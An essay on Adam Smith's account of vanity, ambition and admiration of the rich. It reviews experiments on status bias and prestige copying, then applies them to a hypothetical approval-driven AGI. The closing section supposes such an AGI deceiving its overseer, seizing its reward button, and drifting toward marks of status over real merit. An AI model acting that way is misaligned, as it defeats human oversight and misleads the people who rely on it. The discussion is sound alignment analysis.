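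A vain person can enjoy praise he knows to be false because, according to Smith, he sees himself as he believes his companions see him, and never as they would see him if they knew the truth. Smith finds this illusion so glaring that he wonders how any rational creature can fall for it.

Tom then leases a car like the owner's, believing that looking rich will bring him the respect that rich people get, and for a while he may be right. Any love of praiseworthiness he still has does little to restrain him, since he is paying for a reputation he knows to be false. Smith's vain man likewise takes on the carriage and splendid way of living of his superiors, without considering that these are praiseworthy only in someone whose position requires them and whose fortune can easily bear the cost. A poor man who "places his glory in being thought rich" takes on the duties that come with that reputation,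 which soon reduce him to beggary and leave him even less like the people he admires than when he started.

Elazar describes a cycle in which admiration encourages the rich to display their wealth, and the display attracts more admiration. Imitators presumably add to this cycle. Now that Tom has his car, the next new recruit will see two such cars to admire in the office car park.

### The ambitious man's excuse

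Smith treats ambition as distinct from vanity, not just a stronger form of it. Elazar notes that Smith contrasts the coxcomb, who pretends to a rank he doesn't have, with "the man of spirit and ambition", who starts from a humble position and works to distinguish himself by real talent. Ambition also differs from greed and prudence. A miser gets furious over a halfpenny, and a prudent man is content if his savings grow a little every year, but an ambitious man wants something great enough to change his rank.

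Suppose Tom wants to run his firm. He works hard and becomes good at the job, but a rival is ahead of him, and he can overtake her only by falsifying his sales figures. Smith says that the road to virtue and the road to high position sometimes lead in opposite directions, and that people seeking fortune then too often abandon virtue. In his own examples, which are political, such people use fraud and intrigue where the law can't reach them, and sometimes murder, rebellion and civil war.

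The ambitious man "flatters himself" that in his new position he will have so many ways to command respect, and will act with such propriety and grace, that his later conduct will "cover, or efface" the foul steps he took to get there. Tom uses this excuse when he tells himself that once he runs the firm he will pay people properly and treat his rival generously, and that by then nobody will care about an old set of figures.

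Someone who wanted only praise would need only to cover up the fraud, and only someone who still wanted to deserve respect would care about effacing it. Tom still wants to deserve respect, but he has put it off, and he eases his conscience by promising to deserve it later. The love of praiseworthiness can therefore be quite strong in someone and still not stop him from committing fraud.

The excuse rests on two predictions: that Tom will behave well once he is in charge, and that his later conduct will make up for the fraud. Smith doesn't dispute the first, though a man who rose by fraud will probably need more lies to protect himself. Smith would consider the second partly right, since he thought success can hide injustice. In *Of Self-Command*, a section of Part VI, he says that people read even the history of the buccaneers with some admiration. The ambitious man can reasonably expect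 applause, but he is wrong about how he will feel when he gets it.

Tom also avoids looking closely at what he is doing. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and our Propensity to Deceive* quotes Smith in Part III, where he says that we so dislike thinking ill of ourselves that we often "purposely turn away our view" from whatever would make us do so. Smith compares a person who examines himself honestly to a surgeon who operates on his own body with a steady hand. Elazar distinguishes this deliberate self-deceit from the illusion that wealth is grand and beautiful, which the imagination produces without anyone choosing it. The illusion makes the owner's position look worth having to Tom, and self-deceit lets him overlook how he is getting it.

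### Caesar and remorse

Smith says that most people who commit crimes to reach high office fail, and commonly get nothing but punishment. Those who succeed are "always most miserably disappointed". They wanted honour more than ease or pleasure, and their crimes have spoiled it. They try to forget through lavish spending, debauchery, public business or war. But they remember what they have done, and conclude that other people must remember it too. Even while crowds cheer them, they imagine disgrace catching up with them.

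Smith's example is Julius Caesar after his victory at Pharsalia. Smith says Caesar had the courage to dismiss his guards but "could not dismiss his suspicions". When Caesar pardoned his opponent Marcellus at the senate's request, he told the senators that he knew of plots against his life but was content to die, because he had lived long enough for both nature and glory. Smith replies that Caesar may have lived long enough for nature, but had "certainly lived too long for real glory", because he was hated by the men whose favour he wanted and whom he still wished to think of as friends.

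Smith's example of Caesar is poor evidence of remorse. Caesar's suspicions were correct, since a group of senators stabbed him to death in 44 BC. A ruler with a clear conscience would also worry about real enemies. The speech Smith reports is calm and doesn't mention guilt, and Smith himself adds that the memory of Pharsalia haunted Caesar. The example better supports the narrower claim that a man who commits a crime to win esteem can lose the esteem of the people he cares about most, and a cheering crowd won't make up for it.

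Smith gives stronger cases in his chapter on praise and praiseworthiness, where he says that murderers whom nobody suspected have sometimes confessed of their own accord. They could not bear to know that they deserved everyone's hatred, and they hoped to die in peace by submitting to it. If so, remorse can be more than a fear of getting caught. But neither Smith nor anyone else would have heard of any murderers who escaped suspicion and felt no remorse.

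Even where remorse is real, it is an unreliable check on ambition, because it comes after the crime. It could have restrained Tom only if he had expected it, and his excuse amounts to predicting that he won't feel it. Remorse also doesn't make the criminal give anything back. Smith's usurper keeps his position and looks for distraction from his guilt, and if he finds it in war, other people suffer.

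Remorse also requires a conscience that still works, and Smith admits that many people's does not. Common thieves and highwaymen often feel no remorse, he says, because they have little sense of how base their conduct is. His general rule is that people who do a disgraceful thing deliberately seldom have much sense of the disgrace, and those who do it habitually have hardly any. This is difficult to reconcile with his statement that the memory of what he has done "never fails" to pursue the ambitious man, who schemes deliberately and may do so for years. By Smith's rule, a person who gets used to wrongdoing by small steps should feel less remorse than one who commits a single terrible crime in a moment of passion.

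Someone who cared only for praise might feel no remorse at all. He would fear exposure, and be miserable if it came, but if his secret were safe he would have nothing to regret. Smith's vain man already lives somewhat like this, taking pleasure in how he looks to the people he has fooled. Smith is confident in remorse because he thinks hardly any human being completely lacks the desire to deserve approval. That reasoning would not apply to an agent that wanted only approval.

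### The poor man's son

In 1759 Smith had already described a man who gets rich and is disappointed. The story is in *Of the Beauty Which the Appearance of Utility Bestows*, the first chapter of Part IV, where Smith argues that people often value a clever means more than the end it serves. A man who is particular about watches will sell one that loses two minutes a day for a couple of guineas, and pay fifty for another that loses less than a minute in a fortnight. The only use of a watch is to tell the time, but this man wanted a perfect machine and may be no more punctual than anybody else.

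Smith describes a poor man's son, "whom Heaven in its anger has visited with ambition", who spends his life pursuing wealth and greatness. The son finds his father's cottage too small, dislikes walking, and thinks servants would save him trouble. He is naturally lazy, and imagines that with a palace and a carriage he would sit still and be content. To get them, he endures more fatigue in the first month than he would have suffered in a lifetime without them. He works night and day to outdo his competitors, serves people he hates, and flatters people he despises. In old age, worn out and ill, he finds that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility" that bring no more peace of mind than a pocket case of tweezers.

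He seems to want ease, although Smith says in the chapter on ambition that vanity, not ease, interests us. Smith partly reconciles the two accounts by bringing in spectators. A man alone on a desert island, he says, might doubt whether a palace or a tweezer-case would add more to his happiness. In society the palace clearly wins, because everyone can see what it is for and enters into the owner's satisfaction, while nobody takes much interest in his tweezers. The palace's only real advantage is the distinction it brings him.

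Yet Smith welcomes the illusion. He writes that it "keeps in continual motion the industry of mankind" and that it first led people to farm the land, found cities and develop the sciences. He also argues that the poor lose little by it. A landlord may look over his fields and imagine eating the whole harvest, but he can eat no more than a peasant. He has to give the rest to the people who cook his food, build his palace and look after his trinkets. Smith says that "an invisible hand" leads the rich to distribute the necessities of life almost as equally as if everyone owned the same amount of land.

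Smith adds that a beggar sunning himself by the road has the security that kings fight for. This is hard to reconcile with his account of the poor man as ashamed and ignored. If the contempt of others hurts as much as Smith says, the beggar has less peace of mind than Smith claims here.

*A dialectical reading of Adam Smith on wealth and happiness* (Matson, 2021) interprets the passage as an open-ended argument between the pursuit of wealth and the pursuit of happiness, which Smith stages to help educate his readers morally. The order of the passage supports this reading. A reader who stopped at the old man's regrets might decide to stay in the cottage. But Smith then remarks that people take this gloomy view when they are sick or low-spirited, and that in good health they find the palace beautiful again. In the next paragraph he credits the illusion with most of civilisation. Smith still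 thinks the old man is right about how little power and riches add to comfort, since he says they appear to the sick man "to be, what they are". He leaves open what someone who knows this should do.

Scholars also disagree about how much a society needs people like the poor man's son. Pearsall, in the thesis *Adam Smith's Circle of Ambition*, argues that Smith thought ambition made commercial economies dynamic and individuals unhappy. Pearsall disputes Samuel Fleischacker's view that by the time Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, he no longer thought vain ambition drove economic growth. If Fleischacker is right, the conflict between growth and happiness is less severe, because a country could grow rich through the savings of prudent people who never wanted a palace. Rathbone (2025), in *"The poor man's son" and Adam Smith's theory of beauty*, reads the story as criticizing a misguided view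 of the beauty of useful things while approving of harmonious systems. That would help explain how Smith could laugh at the tweezer-case and still admire the cities and sciences that the same taste helped create.

The poor man's son mainly loses his happiness. His talents are real, he commits no crime, and other people benefit from his work. Smith mentions his flattery as one more hardship, though serving people he hates and despises must have harmed his integrity somewhat. In old age he broods on injuries he imagines others have done to him, while the ambitious man Smith described in 1790 is tormented by what he did to others. The poor man's son overestimated how much comfort a palace would bring him, whereas the ambitious man expected honour and made himself unworthy of it in the pursuit. Smith had also blamed ambition for injustice in 1759, but in another chapter, not in the story of the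 poor man's son.

### How the drift happens

Smith explains most clearly in *Of Self-Command* why such a change can be gradual. Following the ancient moralists, he distinguishes passions that drive people from their duty from passions that seduce them from it. Fear and anger are of the first kind, and can be difficult to control even for a moment. The love of applause is of the second kind. It is always easy to resist for a short time, but its "continual solicitations" can lead a person far astray over a lifetime. Tom could have told the truth about his weekend on any one Monday with little effort, but he would have had to make that effort every Monday for years.

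Putting this together with the cases in *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments* gives the following account, though Smith never sets it out as a sequence:

1. Tom wants to be respected and to deserve respect, and at first good work brings him both.
2. He finds that behaving like the owner and looking rich bring more respect for less trouble, so he puts more of his effort into them.
3. Each change is small, and he could easily have resisted it, so none of them alarms him.
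4. He has to keep up his new reputation, which costs money and makes it embarrassing to go back.
5. When honesty would cost him a promotion, he gives up honesty and promises himself to make amends later.
6. He may come to believe that high position is itself what deserves respect.

The first five steps change what Tom does, but he could go through all of them still knowing what deserves respect and wanting to deserve it. The sixth changes what he values. His current colleagues would see little difference, but it would show if he moved to a firm where people admired careful work and thought expensive cars silly. If only his behaviour had changed, he would probably be relieved, sell the car and go back to working carefully. If his values had changed, he would think his new colleagues dull and wonder why they weren't impressed. Self-approval, which kept half the effort on merit in the earlier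 worked model, would now pull him towards display.

Habit might also have weakened his wish to deserve respect without changing his idea of what deserves it. He would then work carefully at the new firm as long as people were checking. Smith's vain man, who practises his virtues in secret, has not reached this point, and Smith seems to have thought that people like him could be cured. Elazar quotes Smith's remark that the "great secret of education is to direct vanity to proper objects".

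Elazar argues that the ambitious have taken the sixth step, and judge themselves by the standards of a society that worships wealth. But Smith's account of remorse shows that the change can't be complete. If wealth had entirely replaced virtue as the standard of the usurper's conscience, he would have met that standard and had no reason to feel ashamed. Elazar allows for this by suggesting that a person's judgment may be corrupt in one matter and sound in another, so that an unjust nationalist may still be a prudent shopkeeper. The usurper could misjudge greatness and still judge murder correctly. He would then feel remorse for the murder, but a man who had harmed nobody and had spent his life getting rich when he might have become wise would feel none. Such a man might be disappointed in old age, like the poor man's son, or he might die thinking that he had done well.

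## Experiments on how people judge the rich and the poor

Smith drew his evidence from history, anecdote and his own observation. Psychologists have since run experiments on three of his claims, or on similar ones: that people admire the rich, that they judge the faults of high-ranking people leniently, and that they copy the great even where the great have nothing to teach. Most of the researchers were testing other theories, so their measures rarely match Smith's terms exactly.

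### What people say about the rich

When researchers ask people directly, the rich get mixed ratings. Much of the evidence comes from the stereotype content model, developed by the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues, which describes opinions of social groups by competence (how capable and skilful a group's members seem) and warmth (how friendly and trustworthy they seem). *Poor but Warm, Rich but Cold (and Competent)* (Durante, Tablante and Fiske, 2017) found that people generally rate those of high social and economic status as more competent than warm. *Pro-Wealth or Anti-Elite Bias?* (Allen, 2024) describes Fiske's later reanalysis of 52 samples from 38 countries. On average, participants rated the rich high in competence and low in warmth, the poor low in competence and high in warmth, and the middle class high in both.

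"Cold" may be too strong a word for how people see the rich. In *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*, 175 people rated the rich and 202 rated the poor, on scales with a midpoint of about 4. The rich averaged 4.7 for competence and 3.9 for warmth, while the poor averaged 4.0 for competence and 4.8 for warmth. The raters saw the rich as competent but neither warm nor cold. Allen also cites experiments from 2020 in which people consistently judged higher earners to be more competent, but income had no reliable connection with how warm they seemed.

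If competence roughly corresponds to what Smith called wisdom, and warmth to part of virtue, then people credit the rich with wisdom but not with that part of virtue, which is about half of the confusion he described. Even this may not be confusion, because someone who rates the rich as competent may be treating their money as evidence of ability. Smith's test was to compare two people of equal merit and unequal fortune, which these surveys don't do.

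Modern crowds envy the rich, although Smith said that the crowd at a royal procession never envies its superiors. According to the stereotype content model, people envy groups that seem competent but cold. They go along with these groups but may sabotage them given the chance. *Admired Rich or Resented Rich?* (Wu, Bai and Fiske, 2018) begins with two Chinese graduate students who were shot dead in their BMW in Los Angeles in 2012. An online comment in China saying that they deserved to die received 3,150 upvotes.

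Smith expected people to envy new fortunes more than old ones. Wu and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese what kinds of rich people came to mind, then had people rate each kind. The ratings were mixed in both countries and don't obviously support a division between envied upstarts and admired old families, though the researchers weren't testing social distance.

Some hostility to the rich comes from a sense of unfairness rather than envy. PsyPost's *Left-leaning support for redistribution stems from perceived unfairness rather than malicious envy* describes four studies in which support for redistribution depended on the belief that the rich often don't deserve their advantages. People who believe this separate fortune from merit, which Smith thought most people fail to do.

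The effect of inequality is less clear than Rasmussen's reading of Smith suggests. Wu and colleagues cite a comparison of 37 national samples in which more unequal societies had more mixed stereotypes. *Lay representations of social class* mentions one experiment in which high earners seemed more competent when portrayed in a very unequal setting, and another in which inequality made both the rich and the poor seem less competent.

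### What quick reactions suggest

People may be unwilling to admit that they admire the rich, or may not know that they do. The Implicit Association Test is meant to get around this by measuring how quickly participants sort words using two keys. In one round they press the same key for "rich" words and good words such as "wonderful", and in another they press the same key for "rich" words and bad words. Someone who is faster when "rich" shares a key with "good" presumably associates the rich more closely with good than with bad.

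*The rich—love them or hate them?* (Horwitz and Dovidio, 2017) compared people's stated attitudes to the rich with their results on a speed test. Fradera (2015) describes the experiments in *They deny it, but the middle classes have a subconscious positive bias*. The participants, American adults who were mostly middle class, were more likely to agree with statements such as "I don't like rich people very much" than with similar statements about the middle class. On the speed test, however, they favoured the rich more than they favoured their own class. Wu and colleagues had expected Chinese participants to react negatively to the rich on such a test, but both Chinese and American participants reacted more positively to the rich than to the middle class.

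The choice of words could have produced some of this, since "prosperous" sounds pleasant and "broke" doesn't, whatever one thinks of the people described. Allen therefore ran four preregistered studies, with the plan recorded before the data came in, that used wages, salaries and photographs of people and houses as well as words. The bias towards the wealthy appeared in all four, though its size varied, and participants still said they preferred the middle class, the working class and the poor. Mattan and Cloutier (2020), in *A registered report on how implicit pro-rich bias is shaped*, analysed data from 767 people and found a stronger bias in men than in women. The data did not support their prediction that income would change this difference.

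The test may reflect a person's surroundings more than his own attitudes, a view Allen discusses. Someone who has seen many advertisements with yachts in them will connect wealth with good things, even if he disapproves of yachts. On this view, the results show that a culture celebrates wealth, but not that each of its members does. Smith described admiration as a feeling people have and act on, so supporting his account would require evidence that the quick reactions affect how people treat one another.

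Admiration for the rich and contempt for the poor, which Smith tended to treat as a single disposition, may be partly separate. Fradera reports an experiment in which participants took two tests, and their bias towards the rich did not predict their bias against the poor. The attitudes they openly expressed towards the two groups were also unrelated. Smith could accept this, since he gave partly different reasons for the two attitudes, but it suggests that a society might reduce one without reducing the other.

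### One rich man or the rich in general

Surveys usually ask about "the rich" as a group, whereas Smith wrote about individuals such as a duke, a king or Caesar. In eight studies with 2,800 participants, published in 2021, Jesse Walker, Stephanie Tepper and Thomas Gilovich found that people rated an unequal distribution as fairer when they saw one individual at the top than when they saw a group there (the abstract appears in National Affairs' *Achievement Unlocked*). In one of the studies, which ScienceAlert describes, about 400 people looked at a magazine cover showing either one billionaire or seven, and then gave their views on inheritance tax.

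Walker's explanation is that people tend to think of talent and hard work when they look at one person at the top, but of luck and the economic system when they look at a whole group. The Psychologist adds that an individual rich person may seem untypical of "the 1%", and so more sympathetic. If so, surveys about the rich as a class probably understate the respect that individual rich people get.

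This supports Smith's claim more than his explanation of it. He thought onlookers share the joy they imagine in a rich man's life, and it is easier to imagine one person's life than the lives of a whole class. But Walker's participants seem to have inferred that the billionaire had earned his money, which is a judgment about merit. And thinking about an individual doesn't make him seem kind, since Durante and colleagues found that people judge even a single high-status person as competent but less warm.

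### Whether rank excuses wrongdoing

Smith complained that people despise a poor man's single lapse more than a fashionable man's constant ones. Horwitz and Dovidio tested a similar idea by having 78 middle-class participants read about a collision between a wealthy driver in a Jaguar and a middle-class driver in an old Toyota, both of whom had taken risks. The participants then rated how careless, bad and blameworthy each driver was. Those who showed a stronger bias towards the rich on the speed test judged the Jaguar driver less harshly, but what participants said about the rich did not predict their judgments.

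This is the best evidence that the quick reactions matter, but the sample was small. The finding also concerns differences among the participants, so it doesn't show that people in general favoured the Jaguar driver. Fradera notes that the researchers wrote the story carefully to avoid bringing stereotypes of the rich to mind, and expects a different result if the story had, for instance, a rich person coldly ignoring a request for help.

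Fragale, Rosen and colleagues (2009), in *The higher they are, the harder they fall*, found the opposite of what Smith would predict. In two studies, observers read about identical actions by people of high and low status. They thought the high-status person had acted more intentionally, and recommended harsher punishment. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *New research shows how the public passes judgment on high profile people* explains that observers think important people can get advice and support, so if they do wrong, it must be out of selfishness. It also suggests that observers enjoy the fall of someone above them because it reassures them that he was never better than they are. That is far from the compassion Smith described for fallen kings, but his kings had mostly lost their thrones through misfortune, and an executive caught cheating is less likely to get pity.

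Evidence from mock trials suggests the opposite. The Korean researchers 홍, 이 and 허 (Hong, Lee and Heo) review two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In these studies, mock jurors thought defendants of low social and economic status were more at fault than those of high status, and more deserving of harsh punishment. In one experiment, jurors read about a murder during a robbery. They gave a harsher sentence to a building worker who had not finished high school and had a public defender than to a businessman with an MBA and a well-known lawyer. The defendants differed in education and legal help as well as money, so we can't tell which of these led to the businessman's lighter sentence.

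The same review describes a Korean study of drink-driving, which is close to Smith's example of intemperance. The more people regarded the driver as a public figure, the more harshly they judged him. Drink-driving endangers others, unlike a lord's drinking at his own table, but the result is still some evidence against Smith's view.

Kakkar, Sivanathan and Gobel (2019), in *Fall from grace*, try to reconcile the conflicting findings on when status protects a wrongdoer by distinguishing two ways of holding high rank. People defer to dominant people out of fear and to prestigious people out of admiration. This distinction suggests that observers would give the benefit of the doubt to someone they admire but not to someone they fear. Hypocrisy also seems to matter. In the first of two preregistered studies in *Strategic Exploitation by Higher-Status People Incurs Harsher Third-Party Punishment*,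 observers punished high-status people more harshly if they had publicly endorsed cooperation before breaking its rules, but did not punish low-status people more harshly for the same hypocrisy.

The stereotype of the rich as competent but not especially warm may explain much of this pattern. If observers think a man is competent, they will suppose he meant to do what he did, and if they also think he is cold, they will suppose he did it for himself. They would then judge him more harshly for his status whenever an act looks calculated. The stereotype would do him little harm after a car crash, which looks like an accident. In the robbery case, jurors may have found it easier to think badly of a labourer. No single experiment has tested this explanation against all of these cases.

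### Copying prestigious people

Smith said that most people are proud to imitate the great in the very qualities that dishonour them. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White offered a theory of why people might copy so indiscriminately. People learn much of what they know from others, so natural selection favoured those who copied the most successful members of their group. To copy someone well, a learner has to get and stay close to them, so learners also evolved a tendency to flatter and serve the people they wanted to learn from. Prestige, in this theory, consists of deference that people give freely in return for the chance to learn.

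Skill can be hard to see because one day's hunting depends a good deal on luck, so a novice may do better to notice whom the other hunters watch and respect. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, explain why he might then copy too much. He can't tell whether a good hunter succeeds because of his bow, tracking, sleep or diet. If he copies everything, he will probably pick up what matters, along with useless things such as a magic charm. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field.

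Jiménez and Mesoudi list wealth, along with job titles and suits, among the cues from which people infer competence, but they point out that people often inherit wealth. Someone who copies a person with inherited wealth may therefore learn nothing useful.

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, tested the theory on children aged three and four. In the first study, 23 children watched a video of two adults playing with a toy, while two bystanders looked at only one of them for ten seconds. The children saw each adult choose between foods, drinks or ways of using a new object, and then chose for themselves. The odds that a child would make the same choice as an adult were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched her. The estimate is rough because the study had so few children, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 4.6.

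A second study, with 48 children, tested whether this influence extended to other fields. When the bystanders had watched a woman use objects, the children followed her choice of objects more often, but not her choice of food. The reverse was true when the bystanders had watched her eat and drink. Overall the children followed the watched woman about 69 per cent of the time in the same field and 52 per cent in the other, where chance would give 50 per cent. They showed no preference for her as a playmate. Only 22 of the 48 would say which woman the bystanders had looked at, and 12 of those were right.

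Adults also seem to care where prestige comes from. In *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021), 397 people began an online quiz on art, geography, languages and guessing weights, in which they could copy another player's answer to any question. In the second round, they could choose what to see about the other players before copying, such as how often each had been copied on the current topic or on a different one. They strongly preferred to see the figures for the current topic. But when the only alternative was a random identification number, they chose the figures for a different topic.

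In this last result, players copied others outside their field of skill, but they had some reason to. Players who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on the others, so popularity in art was some evidence of ability in geography. They were also cautious when they had only this weak cue or the random number to go on, copying on 7 per cent of the possible occasions, compared with 14 to 20 per cent when they had better information.

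People don't always use prestige so sensibly. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which adults designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other players had looked at each design. They relied on these viewing times even though they were unrelated to how well the arrowheads worked. When the players could also see the scores, they used viewing times and scores about equally. In the earlier version of Brand's quiz, by contrast, people used prestige only when it was related to success and they couldn't see success directly.

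Jiménez and Mesoudi offer mostly anecdotes for the influence of celebrities outside their fields, and they call the evidence for prestige-based copying in general mixed. Researchers also disagree about the origin of such copying. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that general learning processes much older than our species could produce the effect in young children, and Chellappoo (2021) argues that two of the studies cited for prestige bias don't clearly favour it over a rival explanation.

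### How to tell the two theories apart

Henrich and Gil-White see deference as part of a learning rule that usually works but misleads people when prestige or wealth stops indicating skill. Smith sees it as a by-product of sympathy that would exist even if nobody had ever learned anything from a rich man. Both theories could be true. Evolution might have made people enjoy contemplating successful lives because those who did so learned more. Henrich and Gil-White's theory would also explain how admirers can be sincerely disinterested, as Smith and Hume insisted, since a learner can benefit from deference without knowing it.

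The theories do differ about what should increase or reduce deference. As in the case of Clara and the owner who inherited his firm, finding out that a rich man has no particular skill should weaken people's deference if they defer in order to learn from him, but not if they defer because they imagine his life is delightful. A good experiment would vary skill and splendour separately, tell participants about both, and measure whom they respect as well as whom they copy.

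A learner gains from deference only if it brings him close to the person he wants to learn from, and Jiménez and Mesoudi observe that he has little chance of this when many others are deferring to the same person. If people defer in order to learn, they should therefore defer most to skilled people within reach, but Smith's examples are mostly of people who admire a king they will never meet.

A defender of the prestige theory could reasonably reply that the disposition evolved in small groups, where everybody was within reach, and that it misfires on people who are out of reach. If so, admiration for distant kings or idle heirs can't refute the theory by itself, and the details of how the disposition misfires would have to help decide. Even a misfiring learning rule should weaken when people get better information about skill, as it did in the quiz but not with the arrowheads.

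The children in Chudek's study copied a woman even though they did not especially want to play with her and mostly could not identify her as the one the bystanders had watched. This looks more like a learning rule than like the admiration Smith described. But copying someone's choice of toy is very different from admiring the rich and great, and people may well do both, for different reasons.

### Verdict on the three claims

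In experiments, people admire the rich only in some respects. They credit the rich with ability and respond favourably to them on timed tests, but they don't consider them especially warm and often say they dislike them. The experiments also contradict Smith's stronger claim that the crowd never envies its superiors. Someone who pursues wealth for esteem can therefore expect to be thought competent, but not necessarily to be liked.

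The claim that people are lenient towards the high-ranking needs even more qualification. Mock jurors are easier on defendants of higher status, which supports Smith, but experiments by Fragale and colleagues contradict any general rule that people excuse wrongdoing by those of high rank. High rank seems to protect people most when their conduct could pass for an accident, and least when it looks selfish or hypocritical.

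The experiments moderately support the claim that people copy those whom others watch and respect. The claim that they do so even outside the field of skill holds only with qualifications, since the children hardly did it and the adults in the quiz did it mainly because they had nothing better to go on. None of these experiments tested Smith's most striking version of the claim, that people copy the vices of the great.

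## Whether an approval-driven AGI would pursue status

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that could do all the intellectual work people do. An AGI that wanted approval would have to win it from people much like those in the experiments, who credit the rich with ability and copy whoever others are watching. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Asterisk), has written at length about how a machine might come to want approval and what could go wrong. He considers a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", which would learn by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain, with a reward function written by its programmers. He starts from a theory of why people want approval.

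### Approval Reward

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that supplies goals and rewards. The hardwired part makes pain feel bad and eating feel good when we are hungry. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he argues that the hardwired part also contains a drive he calls Approval Reward. This drive makes us feel good when someone seems pleased with us or what we are doing, and bad when someone seems displeased.

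The drive acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. If Clara, from the office example, explains an idea to Ben and he looks delighted with her, she feels a burst of pleasure. Later, alone at her desk, she can get a fainter one by imagining how pleased Ben would be to see her working.

How much we care about someone's opinion depends on whether we see them as a friend or an enemy, and on how strongly our bodies react when we think about them, which reflects how important they seem to us. Byrnes calls the people who rate highly on both counts "friends and idols". Thirteen-year-olds, for instance, copy seventeen-year-olds but ignore the opinions of forty-year-olds, or deliberately offend them.

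Byrnes traces many kinds of behaviour to this drive. People seek credit and avoid blame, and they seek prestige because they want others to like and admire them. They follow the norms of their friends and idols, which may favour honesty, ruthlessness or a style of dress, and they criticise people who break those norms, partly to show where they stand. They also take pride in keeping the norms when nobody is watching, because imagined approval is pleasant too. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may think about how they look from the outside ten thousand times a day, usually too briefly to notice. He noticed himself doing it when someone who mattered to him praised one of his blog posts and he felt an urge to reread it. He thinks he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

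Byrnes disagrees with writers who regard prestige as the real aim behind people's pursuit of approval. He thinks that when he brings a friend good news, her pleasure rewards him immediately, and her higher opinion of him afterwards is a bonus. He considers the dispute minor, since both theories predict much the same behaviour in people, but it could matter more for a machine. An AGI that planned ahead for prestige would have a motive to deceive people whenever it could get away with it, while one that enjoyed the thought of doing what people approve of might not.

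The theory also explains why powerful people end up among flatterers. They can choose their company, and flatterers are pleasant. Their subordinates also feel an unusually strong urge to please them, because the drive gives most weight to important people. Byrnes thinks of himself as frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong urge to please and impress them at once. Smith blamed flattery at court mainly on the ignorance and pride of princes. If Byrnes is right, even an honest adviser to a sensible prince may become a flatterer without meaning to.

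Approval Reward is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes places the responsible neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but as far as he knows nobody has identified them. He has argued for the theory from general principles of neuroscience and from everyday observation, but the latter is weak support. He says that people who rebel against one set of norms are almost certainly following another, so the theory fits both conformists and rebels, and few anecdotes could count against it. If the theory is wrong about people, an engineer could still build such a drive into a machine, but human experience would be a poor guide to how the machine would behave.

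### Byrnes and Smith compared

| | Smith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| What makes approval pleasant | Noticing that someone shares our feelings | Noticing that someone feels good about us |
| Whose approval counts most | For a wise person, that of the wise; for most people, that of the rich and great | That of friends and of people who seem important |
| Who judges us when we are alone | The impartial spectator, who knows the facts and has no stake | An imagined friend or idol, with that person's tastes |
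| Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it | Two separate desires | Two effects of one drive |
| Why people admire the rich | They imagine a perfectly happy life | No particular explanation |
| What restrains a wrongdoer | Conscience, and remorse afterwards | Pride, and the thought of getting caught |

The biggest difference is in the imagined judge. Smith's impartial spectator can overrule the crowd, but Byrnes's imagined judge is a particular admired person and has that person's prejudices. If Clara idolised the firm's owner, who boasts that he never reads a report, she might feel proud of not reading them either. In this respect Byrnes's account of pride is closer to Elazar's "wealth-worshipping spectator" than to Smith's account of conscience.

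If wanting praise and wanting to deserve it come from a single drive, a programmer may not be able to give a machine the second desire without the first. Smith, however, could describe a person in whom one desire was strong and the other weak.

Approval Reward explains why people want esteem, but not why they give it to the rich. Predicting what an approval-driven machine would do therefore also requires knowing what its approvers admire.

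### The drift argument for a machine

Suppose Clara's firm installs a brain-like AGI to write reports and advise the managers. The argument that it would drift towards status has five premises:

1. People's approval rewards the AGI.
2. Those people respond to visible marks of merit, at least when they can't see the merit itself.
3. The AGI can acquire the marks more easily than the merit.
4. It learns to do whatever brings approval.
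5. Nothing corrects it.

If all five are true, the AGI will put more and more of its effort into the marks, much as Tom did when he leased a car like the owner's.

Byrnes expects the first premise to be false by default, because brain-like AGI would have "no Approval Reward at all" unless programmers deliberately put it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that. Almost all the reward functions in the research literature respond to what a system does, whereas Approval Reward responds to what it is thinking. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests that programmers would have to find the AGI's internal concepts of human emotions, make sure it used those concepts when it thought about people, and connect the resulting thoughts to reward. The AGI might first watch a lot of video and then talk with live people, who would say "great!"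 when it solved a problem for them.

Programmers could also use approval more crudely, by having Clara secretly press a button that rewards the AGI whenever she sees it following the rules. Byrnes thinks the AGI would then acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them, and would be ready to deceive her when deception served that desire better. If it could see the button, it would want her to press it, and might eventually seize it. Such a machine would have what Smith called the love of praise without any love of praiseworthiness, a combination he thought hardly any human had.

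An AGI that cared nothing for approval might still pursue status, because people give money, access and trust to those they admire. Byrnes notes that a person without Approval Reward could seek prestige as a means to something else. Building an AGI without Approval Reward would remove one motive for seeking status but leave this practical one.

### What would take the place of wealth

The second premise depends on what people would admire in a machine, which has no fine clothes or carriage to display. They might admire it for seeming competent if it wrote fluently and never hesitated. Its influence could also impress them. A manager who knows that three ministries follow the AGI's advice may be slow to question it. And if millions of people already admire it, newcomers may take that as a recommendation, just as players in the arrowhead experiment relied on how long others had looked at a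 design.

Smith's main explanation of why people admire the rich hardly applies to any of these marks. People admire a duke because they imagine enjoying his life, but few would imagine enjoying life as a computer program. They would mostly treat the marks as evidence of ability, so Goodhart's law fits the AGI better than it fits Smith's case, which it covers only in part. Better information about the AGI's work should then reduce any respect it hadn't earned. Smith's remarks on success apply more easily to an AGI. He observed that people admired confident quacks and thought Caesar magnanimous because he had won, and they could make the same mistakes about a confident AGI with some famous successes.

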